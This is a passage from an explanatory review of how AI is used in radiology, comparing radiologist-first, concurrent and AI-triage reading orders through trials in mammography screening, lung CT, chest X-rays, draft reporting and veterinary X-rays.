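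The same recommendations report that AI saved as much as 23% to 29% of the time, with accuracy maintained. *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* found a smaller effect. Radiologists took 36 seconds per examination with AI and 41 without it. The saving was larger when they had an overview image and interactive navigation (32 seconds instead of 39) than when they had neither (40 instead of 42), so much of the benefit may come from getting to the right slice quickly. These figures compare concurrent AI with no AI and do not measure the performance of second reading.

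### Reading times in routine work

People in a reader study know they are being timed, and they aren't interrupted by phone calls. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023) instead used times recorded by the viewing system of a South Korean hospital. Eleven radiologists read 18,680 chest X-rays as part of their normal work over four months in 2021. They could see the AI results during only two of those months.

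| Average seconds per X-ray | AI hidden | AI shown |
|---|---|---|
| All X-rays | 14.8 | 13.3 |
| AI detected no abnormality | 13.1 | 10.8 |
| AI detected an abnormality | 18.4 | 18.6 |

All the time saved came from X-rays on which the AI detected nothing. Shin and colleagues suggest that a negative AI result gives radiologists the confidence to finish sooner, whereas a positive one gives them something to check and describe. But the two periods were not quite comparable. The AI detected an abnormality in 37.4% of the X-rays when radiologists could see its results and in 44.5% when they could not. The radiologists could see the AI's scores in their work list, so they may have picked easier cases.

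Breast imaging shows a similar pattern. In the tomosynthesis study, radiologists saved the most time, about 30%, on examinations with the lowest AI scores. Gleeson and colleagues report that AI shortens the reading of normal mammograms and slightly lengthens that of abnormal ones. If this holds generally, screening programmes could save the most time, since nearly all their images are normal. But Shin and colleagues also cite a study by Kim and colleagues at health screening centres, where the median reading time for a chest X-ray rose from 14 to 19 seconds with AI. Normal X-rays took longer to read and abnormal ones took less time. Shin and colleagues think the results may differ because the study had different patients and used an older version of the software.

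A randomised trial of chest CT avoids the weakness of comparing one period with another. In *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues compared routine readings with and without an AI nodule tool in 911 people who had chosen to have a health check. According to Radiology Business' *New real-world evidence supports the use of AI in lung cancer screening*, readings with AI took an average of 15 seconds longer, a difference that could be due to chance, and led to twice as many recommendations for follow-up scans. ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (2026) reports that radiologists found nodules in 52.9% of people when they used AI and 32.6% when they didn't.

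No one in either group was diagnosed with lung cancer during the reported follow-up. The trial of 911 people was too small to show whether finding more nodules and doing more scans would eventually save lives. The researchers told AuntMinnie that saving time will probably require better integration of the AI with older hospital systems. Results are more favourable under controlled conditions. *AI support enhances lung nodule detection* describes a 2026 study by Schroeder and colleagues in which radiologists with AI found more nodules on chest CT and read faster.

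### Editing a draft written by the AI

In the newest form of concurrent reading, the AI drafts the report. Developers train a model on many scans paired with radiologists' reports until it can write a report for a new scan. The radiologist opens the scan and the draft together, checks the draft against the scan, then corrects and signs it. Unlike a mark on the image, the draft includes a description and often a diagnosis. But it doesn't show what the model overlooked, so the radiologist has to notice what is missing from a report that looks complete.

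Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Astra*, tested a model of this kind. Researchers at Tsinghua University, the Alibaba Group and other institutions had trained it on 90,678 CT scans of the chest and abdomen and the accompanying reports. Three junior and three mid-level radiologists at a hospital that had not contributed training data wrote reports with and without the model's drafts. Two senior radiologists then scored the reports without knowing which had involved AI.

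| Average drafting time | Without draft | With draft | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, junior | 379.5 s | 271.5 s | 28.5% |
| Chest, mid-level | 539 s | 373 s | 30.7% |
| Abdomen, junior | 467 s | 391.5 s | 16.1% |
| Abdomen, mid-level | 442.5 s | 415 s | 6.1% |

Radiologists saved less time on abdominal scans, but their reports improved. Completeness scores rose by 11.0% among junior radiologists and 11.6% among mid-level radiologists, and accuracy scores rose by 8.8% and 8.7%. The abdomen contains many organs, and the AI drafts included small findings, such as kidney cysts, that radiologists often leave out. Checking those findings took up some of the time saved on writing. In one chest scan, the model missed a small pouch in the windpipe and the radiologist working alone missed a tiny nodule, but the edited draft covered nearly everything.

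The model's developers produced these results with only six radiologists, none of them senior. The scores also don't measure how many errors in the drafts survived editing, which is the most important question about this workflow. A report can gain several correct findings from a draft and still repeat a wrong one. To measure this, researchers would have to identify the errors in each draft, or plant some, and count how many remained in the signed report.

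In a different design, the radiologist writes the report and the AI completes the sentences. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first proposes a list of findings for the radiologist to correct. As the radiologist types, it suggests the next words in grey, but only if the model's estimated probability for them is above 0.5. The radiologist can press a key to accept them or keep typing. Three radiologists each reported 50 chest X-rays with and without this help.

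The average time to write a report fell from 114 seconds without AI to 105 with it, a 7.8% saving that could be due to chance. One radiologist was 27% faster, another 11% faster and the third 9% slower. The first two accepted about two thirds of the AI's suggestions and the third only 41%, so the time saved seems to depend on how readily the radiologist accepts them. Reports that had taken a long time without AI were 18% faster with it. Some of that gain would appear even if the AI did nothing, because a report that took unusually long once tends to take less time when it is written again.

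The timer ran from the first keystroke to the last, so it missed any time the radiologist spent looking at the X-ray before typing. The researchers judged quality by automatically comparing the finished reports with the original hospital reports. The score for the main findings was 0.37 with AI and 0.40 without it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and this difference too could be due to chance. No radiologist checked the finished reports for errors, and with 50 X-rays a modest increase in wrong findings would be hard to detect. Pellegrini and colleagues also found that the suggestions depended on the usual wording of reports as well as on the image. A suggested phrase may therefore sound right because radiologists often write it, even if it doesn't fit the patient.

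### Time saved or time not spent looking

The main objection to concurrent reading is that radiologists may be faster because they look less, and the figures from routine practice make this a serious worry. Radiologists in the South Korean hospital saved time only on X-rays where the AI had detected nothing, and on those X-rays only they could catch an abnormality the AI had missed. Shin and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we can't tell whether the radiologists would have spent the 2.3 seconds they saved hesitating over healthy lungs or searching properly. Wang and colleagues see an advantage in their drafts letting radiologists move some effort from searching for abnormalities to checking and refining the text, but an opponent would see the same shift as the danger.

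Studies that measured accuracy as well as speed are more reassuring, up to a point. In the Taiwanese and Chinese lung studies, readers with concurrent AI were faster than unaided readers and found more nodules. But total sensitivity can rise even if readers search less carefully, because the marked nodules outnumber the unmarked ones. In the Taiwanese study, the software marked 86% of the nodules, and readers using it had a sensitivity of 80%. Readers would reach about 80% if they accepted 90% of the marked nodules and found only 20% of the unmarked ones, but also if they accepted 83% and found 60%. Only a separate count of how many AI-missed nodules the readers found can show whether they searched carefully or looked mainly at the marks.

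Supporters reply that radiologists' time is limited. Spending less of it on normal images leaves more for difficult ones, and tired radiologists also miss things. Supporters can also argue that the safety-net effect may weaken the search in radiologist-first reading too. Department managers would decide whether to use the saved minutes for difficult cases or to schedule more patients, and the timing studies did not track how the time was used.

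The objection is most serious for trainees, who have yet to learn what a full search involves. Singh and colleagues warn of "never skilling", in which trainees who always read with AI fail to develop the judgement to work without it. They suggest using concurrent reading selectively, with regular periods of second reading or reading without AI. A department that did this would save less time than it had hoped, and most of the loss would be among its slowest readers. In the Taiwanese study, junior readers took 183 seconds per scan without AI, while senior readers took 128.

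## The case for letting the AI sort the cases

In both radiologist-first and concurrent reading, a radiologist and the AI read every case. Supporters of AI sorting think this wastes effort in screening, where nearly every woman is healthy. If the AI reads every mammogram first, a programme can reduce human readings of those least likely to show cancer and keep them for the rest. Some supporters want at least one radiologist to read every case, while others would let the AI clear some cases alone.

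### Separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol argued in *Beyond Assistance*, a 2025 editorial in the journal Radiology, that radiologists and AI should have "complementary yet separate responsibilities" (quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*). They think an AI that does the same task alongside radiologists helps little, because radiologists don't know when to trust it, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to the AI and sometimes dismiss its correct findings, a mistake he calls automation neglect.

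The editorial describes several ways to do this. The AI can prepare a case, for instance by summarising the patient's records, before the radiologist interprets the images. Or the radiologist can interpret the images and leave the AI to write the report and suggest follow-up. Neither arrangement gives the radiologist a second opinion on the image. In "case allocation", which Rajpurkar considers the most promising, the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the rest. A hospital could also change its arrangement to suit the circumstances. RSNA gives the example of a trauma centre that has the AI go first on chest X-rays overnight and the doctor go first when teaching trainees.

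If only one party reads a case, no one has to combine two opinions. An economic model of radiologists' decisions also favours assigning most cases to either the radiologist or the AI rather than both. But someone has to write the rule for which cases the AI may handle alone, and a mistake in that rule would affect every case it covers. Rajpurkar and Topol have no trial of their own and call for pilot programmes with published results. Rajpurkar says "We're not there yet" about AI that could handle the same range of tasks as a senior trainee. The largest tests of sorting come from breast screening, and they were more cautious than letting the AI handle some cases alone because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

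### How MASAI sorted the mammograms

MASAI is the only randomised trial of AI in mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Sixteen radiologists read mammograms from both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's to read.

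In the AI group, only mammograms with the top score of 10 went to two radiologists. The software also flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists in MASAI knew the AI's score before they began reading, because it appeared in the work list and on the screen. They saw the AI's marks only at the end of the reading, and the software produced none for scores below 8. If the mammogram with the faint density scored 10, the radiologist would know that cancer was fairly likely, search the image without marks, and then check the marks. If it scored 6, the radiologist would know that cancer was very unlikely and would have no marks to check.

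The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists, an effect Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". They hoped radiologists would recall fewer healthy women when they knew the risk was low and miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, report how much the risk varied among the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

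| AI score | Mammograms | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers found | Mammograms read per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Suppose a faint density is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it, whatever their score. At the rates in the table, a woman with this density would have about a 0.2% chance of cancer if her score was between 1 and 7, and about a 44% chance if it was 10. It would then be sensible to recall a woman who scored 10 but not one who scored between 1 and 7. This reasoning fails if the score is low because the AI overlooked the density. The radiologist has then seen something the score doesn't take into account, and should give the score less weight.

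The radiologists still used their own judgment. Among these women, the software flagged 490 mammograms as extra high risk. The radiologists recalled 189 of the women flagged, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. These 136 women accounted for more than half of all the cancers found with AI.

### What MASAI found

| Whole trial | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
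| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings. The researchers counted readings but did not time them. From the first 80,000 women's results, Lång and colleagues estimated a saving of 4.6 months' work for one radiologist, assuming a rate of 50 mammograms an hour.

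The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI-supported screening would be acceptable if this rate was no more than 20% higher than with double reading. Gommers and colleagues report a rate 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This meets the researchers' criterion but doesn't show that the AI workflow reduces interval cancers. The rise in sensitivity, however, is statistically significant.

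Sensitivity seems to have risen here without an equal fall in interval cancers. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of only about 11, although radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening. Some of this may be chance, but the groups were alike at the start, so most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed undetected until the next screening or later. Finding a dangerous tumour two years early could save a woman's life, but finding one that would never have caused symptoms is overdiagnosis and leads to unnecessary treatment.

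The types of extra cancer detected are fairly reassuring. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, and none of the increase was in the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group, 75 compared with 89. If the extra detections were useful, radiologists should find fewer advanced cancers at the next round of screening.

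### PRAIM and its safety net

In PRAIM, the German study reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, two radiologists still read every mammogram. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software, Vara MG, used separate models to identify mammograms that were very probably normal and those that were very probably abnormal. It labelled 56.7% "normal" in the radiologists' work list.

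The software classified another 1.5% as highly suspicious, but radiologists first read these mammograms without seeing that rating or any marks. If a radiologist called one normal, the software displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The developers call this the safety net. It lets the radiologist form an opinion before seeing the AI's, although the AI has already read every mammogram. The radiologist's first opinion is not wholly independent, however, because the missing "normal" label reveals that the software did not clear the mammogram.

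Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the software displayed this alert for 2,233. Radiologists changed their assessment for 1,077, recalled 541 and found cancer in 204, about 12% of all the cancers in the group. The study counts these 204 as cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed, although in some cases the other radiologist might have flagged the case. Radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

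After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, a rate 17.6% higher (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, so overdiagnosis is a greater worry than in MASAI. The study did not yet have figures for interval cancers.

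### How the choice of viewer biased PRAIM

PRAIM was not a randomized trial. Radiologists chose between the Vara viewer and their usual software for each mammogram, and a woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists submitted the report through the Vara viewer. They made this choice after the software had put its labels in the work list. Some radiologists read the "normal" mammograms in the Vara viewer and then switched to their usual software for the others.

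They had practical reasons. For part of the study, the Vara viewer could not enlarge all four images of a mammogram at once. Radiologists also found it easier to discuss a suspicious case at the consensus conference if they had all annotated it in the same viewer. As a result, "normal" mammograms made up 59.4% of the AI group and 53.3% of the comparison group. For that reason alone, radiologists could expect to find fewer cancers in the AI group.

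To correct for this, the researchers estimated a propensity score *p* for each mammogram, which is the probability that it would end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the software had labelled it normal. They then used overlap weighting, which counts each mammogram in the AI group as 1 − *p* and each one in the comparison group as *p*. For example, if two radiologists use the Vara viewer for 90 of 100 "normal" mammograms and for 30 of 100 others, *p* is 0.9 for the normal ones and 0.3 for the others.

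| | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| "Normal" mammograms (*p* = 0.9) | 90 × 0.1 = 9 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 |
| Other mammograms (*p* = 0.3) | 30 × 0.7 = 21 | 70 × 0.3 = 21 |
| Share "normal" before weighting | 75% | 12.5% |
| Share "normal" after weighting | 30% | 30% |

The weighting makes the two groups alike in who read the mammograms and how the software had labelled them. It also gives little weight to radiologists who almost always or almost never used the Vara viewer, since they have few readings in one of the groups to compare with the other.

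The adjustment changed the results a great deal, so readers have to trust the statistical model. Without the adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, about 8% more than the 6.0 in the comparison group, and recalled more women in the AI group (44.5 compared with 38.4 per 1,000). The researchers tried other adjustment methods and got similar results. When they replaced the AI with a pretend intervention that could have no effect, the model estimated a difference in detection of only 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%.

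The model could not correct for radiologists switching viewers because they noticed something suspicious in a mammogram. Such switching would move cancers into the comparison group and make the AI look worse at finding them, so it can't explain the rise in detection. It would also move recalls out of the AI group, which could make the AI's recall rate look lower than it was.

### What the sorting itself contributed

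MASAI and PRAIM each compared a whole AI workflow with double reading, so neither can isolate the effect of reading order. In MASAI's AI group, radiologists did fewer readings, saw the AI's scores from the start and its marks at the end, and were instructed to recall the women at highest risk. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Any of these could have affected the results.

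The extra cancers are more likely to have been found because of the scores, the marks or the instruction to recall than because of the sorting alone. Sorting took one of the two radiologists away from 92% of the mammograms and added none to the rest, and one radiologist working as before is unlikely to find more cancers than two. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study that supports this explanation. Radiologists in that study still double-read the mammograms, but with AI support, and found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 5.7 in similar women screened earlier. They also recalled slightly more women.

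Hernström and colleagues also cite Swedish and Hungarian studies in which one radiologist plus the AI as a separate reader found only 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain may be due to different software or to radiologists seeing the AI's scores and marks while they read. The second explanation would favour showing radiologists the scores and marks early, but comparisons between countries and products are weak evidence for it. A direct test would keep the sorting rule the same and vary only the point at which radiologists saw the scores and marks.

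### The British trial

A British trial called EDITH will test whether AI can replace one of the two readers on most mammograms. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. The researchers will measure interval cancers, workload and how well each AI system works for different groups of women, and will ask women and staff what they think of the AI. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* puts the number at nearly 700,000 over three years and says a specialist will still see every scan.

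The Department of Health and Social Care's *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025) announced the trial, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave April 2025 as the expected start of testing. Recruitment began in Cambridge on 23 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, so there are no results yet. Britain invites women for screening every three years, so counting interval cancers over the full gap between screenings would take three years after the last woman's mammogram.

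The EDITH trial could provide direct evidence on whether the AI or the specialists should read first. dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer* reports that researchers will randomly assign women to ordinary double reading or to one of two groups with AI. NDTV, citing the BBC, says the AI will grade mammograms before the specialists in one of these groups and after them in the other. dpa-AFX describes a different procedure, in which "NHS experts" first judge whether cancer is likely and one or two experts then check the images, but it may have confused the experts with the AI. If NDTV is right, the trial will compare the two orders in randomised groups, though the groups may differ in other ways too.

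In LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, said the trial could free up radiologists' time but "won't be a quick fix" for the radiologist shortage. More than a fifth of Britain's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030.

### Cases that no one reads

In MASAI, radiologists did about 30,000 readings to find six cancers in the low-risk group. To save more time, a screening programme could leave these mammograms to the AI. Opponents object that no radiologist would then have a chance to notice a cancer the AI missed.

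The PRAIM researchers calculated what would have happened if no one had read the mammograms labelled "normal". The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%. The adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than with double reading, and the recall rate 15.0% lower. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the software had labelled normal, and 20 of them had cancer. Leaving those mammograms unread would have spared the other 1,885 women a recall but delayed the 20 cancer diagnoses.

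Other studies suggest a similar balance. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of past tomosynthesis examinations in which sorting would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, readers flagged 269 women who turned out to have cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*, the AI alone would have found 246 of them, two radiologists 250, and one radiologist with the AI 261. Supporters conclude that two radiologists miss cancers too, and that the time saved could go to women who need further tests.

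These studies mostly judge the AI by cancers found at screening, and it does much worse on those that everyone missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that in Norway, a newer version of one program gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version, but to only about 45% of interval cancers with both versions. Radiologists missed those interval cancers too, so leaving low-scoring mammograms unread wouldn't necessarily add to the number missed. But many women who later have an interval cancer would get an all-clear from the AI alone.

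People reading a case can also use information that isn't in the image. In the first MASAI analysis, radiologists recalled 440 women despite a score below 10, and 114 of them had reported symptoms such as a lump. A programme without a human reader for these women would need another way to act on the symptoms they report. Lång and colleagues also note that the legal position of an AI that decides alone is unresolved, and they regard giving the radiologist the final say as a practical way to meet existing requirements.

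### Attention to cases that the AI calls normal

Keeping one radiologist on every case helps only if that radiologist still reads the images carefully. Opponents doubt that anyone can stay alert through thousands of mammograms that the AI has labelled low-risk. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for a mammogram labelled "normal" and 30 seconds for one without a label. The researchers suggest that the label may reduce false alarms through automation bias.

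PRAIM's figures allow a rough check, because the software also assessed mammograms in the comparison group without showing its results in the usual viewer. Among those labelled "normal", radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 women in the comparison group (0.23 per 1,000). Less careful reading could explain the gap, but so could radiologists switching viewers when they saw something suspicious, and the numbers are small. Radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of these mammograms to the consensus conference, so those using the Vara viewer were still raising suspicions.

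MASAI can't settle the matter, because the researchers never ran the AI on the comparison group's mammograms, so no one knows how many cancers two radiologists would have found among women with low scores. Supporters can reply that cancers missed through inattention should eventually appear as interval cancers, and the AI group did not have more of these overall. They can add that even if radiologists had missed all six cancers they found in the low-risk group, they would still have found 238 in the AI group, compared with 203 under double reading.

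That reply holds only if the AI keeps giving cancers high scores. If a software update or a new mammography machine made it score more cancers as low-risk, the programme would need radiologists alert enough to notice. Hiding the scores would help only partly, because MASAI's radiologists could tell from the separate single-reading list that the AI had not given a mammogram its top score. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the AI as evidence of its safety accumulates.

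## Whether the order changes the diagnosis

Most studies of AI in radiology compare readers who have the software with readers who don't. To find out whether the order matters, researchers have to give all readers the same AI and change only when they see its result. Few have done this with experts. The most detailed attempt is the experiment with veterinary X-rays in which readers seldom revised their provisional reads.

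### Forty X-rays of dogs

Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, completed the experiment in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022). Each examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each. Eleven saw the AI's results as soon as the X-ray opened. The other eight recorded provisional answers for all 33 findings, clicked a button to reveal the AI's results, and could then revise their answers. The researchers balanced the groups for experience, with a median of nine years in both.

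For each finding, the AI displayed a confidence from 0% to 100% and added a red flag if the confidence was 60% or more. The reference answers came from 10 to 13 radiologists who had read each X-ray independently. A finding counted as present if at least half of them had identified it. By that standard, 7% of the findings were present, and the AI flagged 11%.

| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional read |
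|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that readers called present | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings that readers called present | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Average time per X-ray | about 190 s | about 190 s |

Readers who saw the AI's results immediately agreed with it more often. The overall gap was only two percentage points because most of the 33 findings are absent from any one X-ray, and both the AI and the readers usually marked them absent. The gap was six points on flagged findings. Fogliato and colleagues count both differences as significant, but they accepted results that chance alone would produce up to 10% of the time, while most researchers allow only 5%.

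Seeing the AI's result at once made little difference for the most serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that the lead radiologist had listed as needing immediate care, the group that saw the result at once answered "present" 67% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing their results, so it needs a new test. If it holds, experts lean on early advice mainly where they think a mistake would matter less.

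### The jump at the flag

A reader may agree with the AI without being influenced by it, because both have noticed the same obvious abnormality. To separate influence from coincidence, the researchers examined findings near the 60% threshold. Findings with 59% and 61% confidence should be about equally visible on the X-ray, and the numbers on the screen are almost the same, but only the 61% finding has a red flag. If readers judged by the image and the number, the share of findings they called present would rise smoothly with confidence. A sudden jump at 60% suggests that they were responding to the flag.

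In simplified form, the researchers fitted the equation

share called present = *a* + *b* × *c* + *J* × *F*,

where *c* is the AI's confidence and *F* is 1 if the AI flagged the finding and 0 if it did not. The term *b* × *c* covers the gradual rise, and *J* is the size of the jump. It was 0.24 for readers who saw the AI's results at once and 0.11 for those who made a provisional read, or 24 and 11 percentage points. The raw figures on either side of the threshold show the same pattern.

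| AI confidence | Flag | Called present, AI shown at once | Called present, AI shown after a provisional read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–59% | No | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% | Yes | 48% | 40% |

The flag probably doesn't explain the entire jump of 0.11, because those readers had given their first answers before any flags appeared and changed few of them. Part of the jump may come from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. That problem would affect both groups, so the 13-point difference between them is a better estimate of how much more the flag influenced readers who saw it from the start.

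### Closer to the AI, but hardly more accurate

The AI matched the reference answers 94% of the time, more often than either group of readers, so following it more closely should have improved accuracy. Readers who did so were 91% accurate, against 90% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As in screening, accuracy is a weak measure, since a reader who marked every finding absent would have scored 93%. The reference answers confirmed 42% of the findings that readers called present in the group that saw the AI at once and 39% in the other, a difference that could also be due to chance.

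Fogliato and colleagues suspected that following the AI's mistakes had cancelled out much of the benefit. They checked this on the findings they expected radiologists to disagree about least, because the reference answers for those should be the most reliable.

| Accuracy on the most reliable findings | AI shown at once | AI shown after a provisional read |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 96% | 94% |
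| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

If these differences are real, showing the AI's result at once raised accuracy by two points when the AI was right and lowered it by four when it was wrong. Showing it at once would then raise overall accuracy if the AI were right more than two thirds of the time. At the AI's overall accuracy of 94%, the average gain would be about 1.6 points (0.94 × 2 − 0.06 × 4). But given the large standard errors, both differences could be due to chance. The two-point gain also came from fewer false alarms, and a missed fracture can matter far more than a false alarm. When the AI was right, readers who saw its result at once missed 11% of the findings that were present, compared with 8% in the other group.

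The reference answers limit what any of these accuracy figures can prove. The researchers chose X-rays on which the original radiologists had disagreed, because easy cases would leave little room for the AI to influence anyone. Agreement among those radiologists was 0.44 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A reader who correctly noticed something that most of them had overlooked would be marked wrong, and there was no biopsy or later examination to show that the reader was right.

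The experiment was also small. Before analysing the data, the researchers estimated that they had about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the AI, and they acknowledge that they could not detect small differences in accuracy. Each reader saw a single view of each dog, without its history, and knew that no animal's treatment depended on the answer. The evidence that reading order affects agreement with the AI is therefore stronger than the evidence for any effect on diagnosis.

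### Seventy revisions

The eight readers who made provisional reads gave 10,560 answers and changed 70 of them after seeing the AI's results. Most answers already matched the AI's, but readers changed only 5% of those that didn't. In 47 of the 70 changes, the reader accepted a flagged finding after first marking it absent, and in 18 the reader dropped a finding that the AI had not flagged. Readers accepted about one in ten of the flags they had initially passed over, an estimate based on the published percentages. Roughly half of all the AI's flags were false, so readers were right to reject many of them.

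Readers who saw the AI's results immediately seemed to take disagreements with it more seriously. When they identified a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they said they would ask a colleague for a second opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% in the group that read the image first. However, some readers never said they would ask, and more experienced readers said so less often.

Reading the X-rays before seeing the AI's results did not make the work longer, unlike in the CT studies of lung nodules. But reading speeds varied so much, from just over a minute per X-ray to more than six, that a real difference could have gone unnoticed. Those who read first also often spent little time on the AI's results, which would reduce their total time. They still felt that the AI had slowed them down, rating its benefit to their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group.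 They found its advice useful for 17% of the X-rays, while the other group found it useful for 36%.

### Judging a lesion that is already marked

Reading order had a larger apparent effect in a breast ultrasound study, *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018). The study's three radiologists judged how likely a lump was to be cancer in each of 500 cases. Another radiologist had already outlined the lumps, so the three did not have to find them. The AI sorted each lump into one of four categories, from benign to malignant.

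The radiologists scored each case without the AI, then scored it again after seeing the AI's category. Four weeks later they scored 450 of the cases with the AI's category on the screen from the start. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Radiologist | Alone | AI shown after own score | AI shown from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (over 20 years' experience) | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
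| 2 (over 10 years) | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| 3 (over 5 years) | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.799 |

On average, the AI improved the score by 0.03 when radiologists read the image first and by 0.07 when they had the AI's reading from the start. Only the improvements in the last column are statistically significant. The AI alone scored 0.865, so the radiologists would have scored higher in either order if they had followed it more closely.

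All three radiologists did the sessions in the same sequence. By the time they saw the AI's category from the start, they had scored every lump twice and had used the software on 500 cases. Four weeks may be enough to forget individual lumps but not to lose that practice, so some of the advantage may come from practice rather than from seeing the AI's category first. In the Chinese lung study, readers did second reading last, so practice may have favored second reading instead. The ultrasound study also had a commercial connection, as the first affiliation on the paper is Koios Medical, a company that develops AI for ultrasound.

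Barinov and colleagues offer a reason why order might matter more in their diagnostic task than in finding lung nodules. In a search, the AI's marks add places to look, and the radiologist can combine them with their own list in either order and get much the same result. A diagnosis has a single answer, so a radiologist who has already chosen one must abandon it to accept a different one from the AI, while a radiologist who hasn't yet decided can treat the AI's category as another piece of evidence. This would help explain why the two lung studies found nearly the same sensitivity in both orders.

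### Knees and heart tracings

*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) compared the two orders in two more diagnostic tasks. Twelve Italian radiologists looked for abnormalities in 240 knee MRI scans. For half of the scans they saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, and for the other half they gave their own diagnosis first. Forty-four heart doctors, 25 of them still in training, interpreted 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers randomly assigned each of these doctors to one order. In both studies they invented the AI's answers to set its accuracy at 80% for knees and 70% for ECGs.

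In both studies, participants were more accurate when the AI came first, and the difference was statistically significant. But the researchers also varied whether the AI's answer came with an explanation. For half of the knee scans in each order, a heat map coloured the areas that had supposedly most influenced the answer. The knee figures below are averages of the results for more and less specialised radiologists.

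| Accuracy | Unaided | Own answer first | AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans, no heat map | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Knee scans, heat map | 80% | 78% | 85% |
| ECGs, doctors in training | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| ECGs, specialists | 66% | 68% | 82% |

(The unaided knee figure covers the scans with and without heat maps together, and the ECG figures are for the AI's diagnosis without an explanation.)

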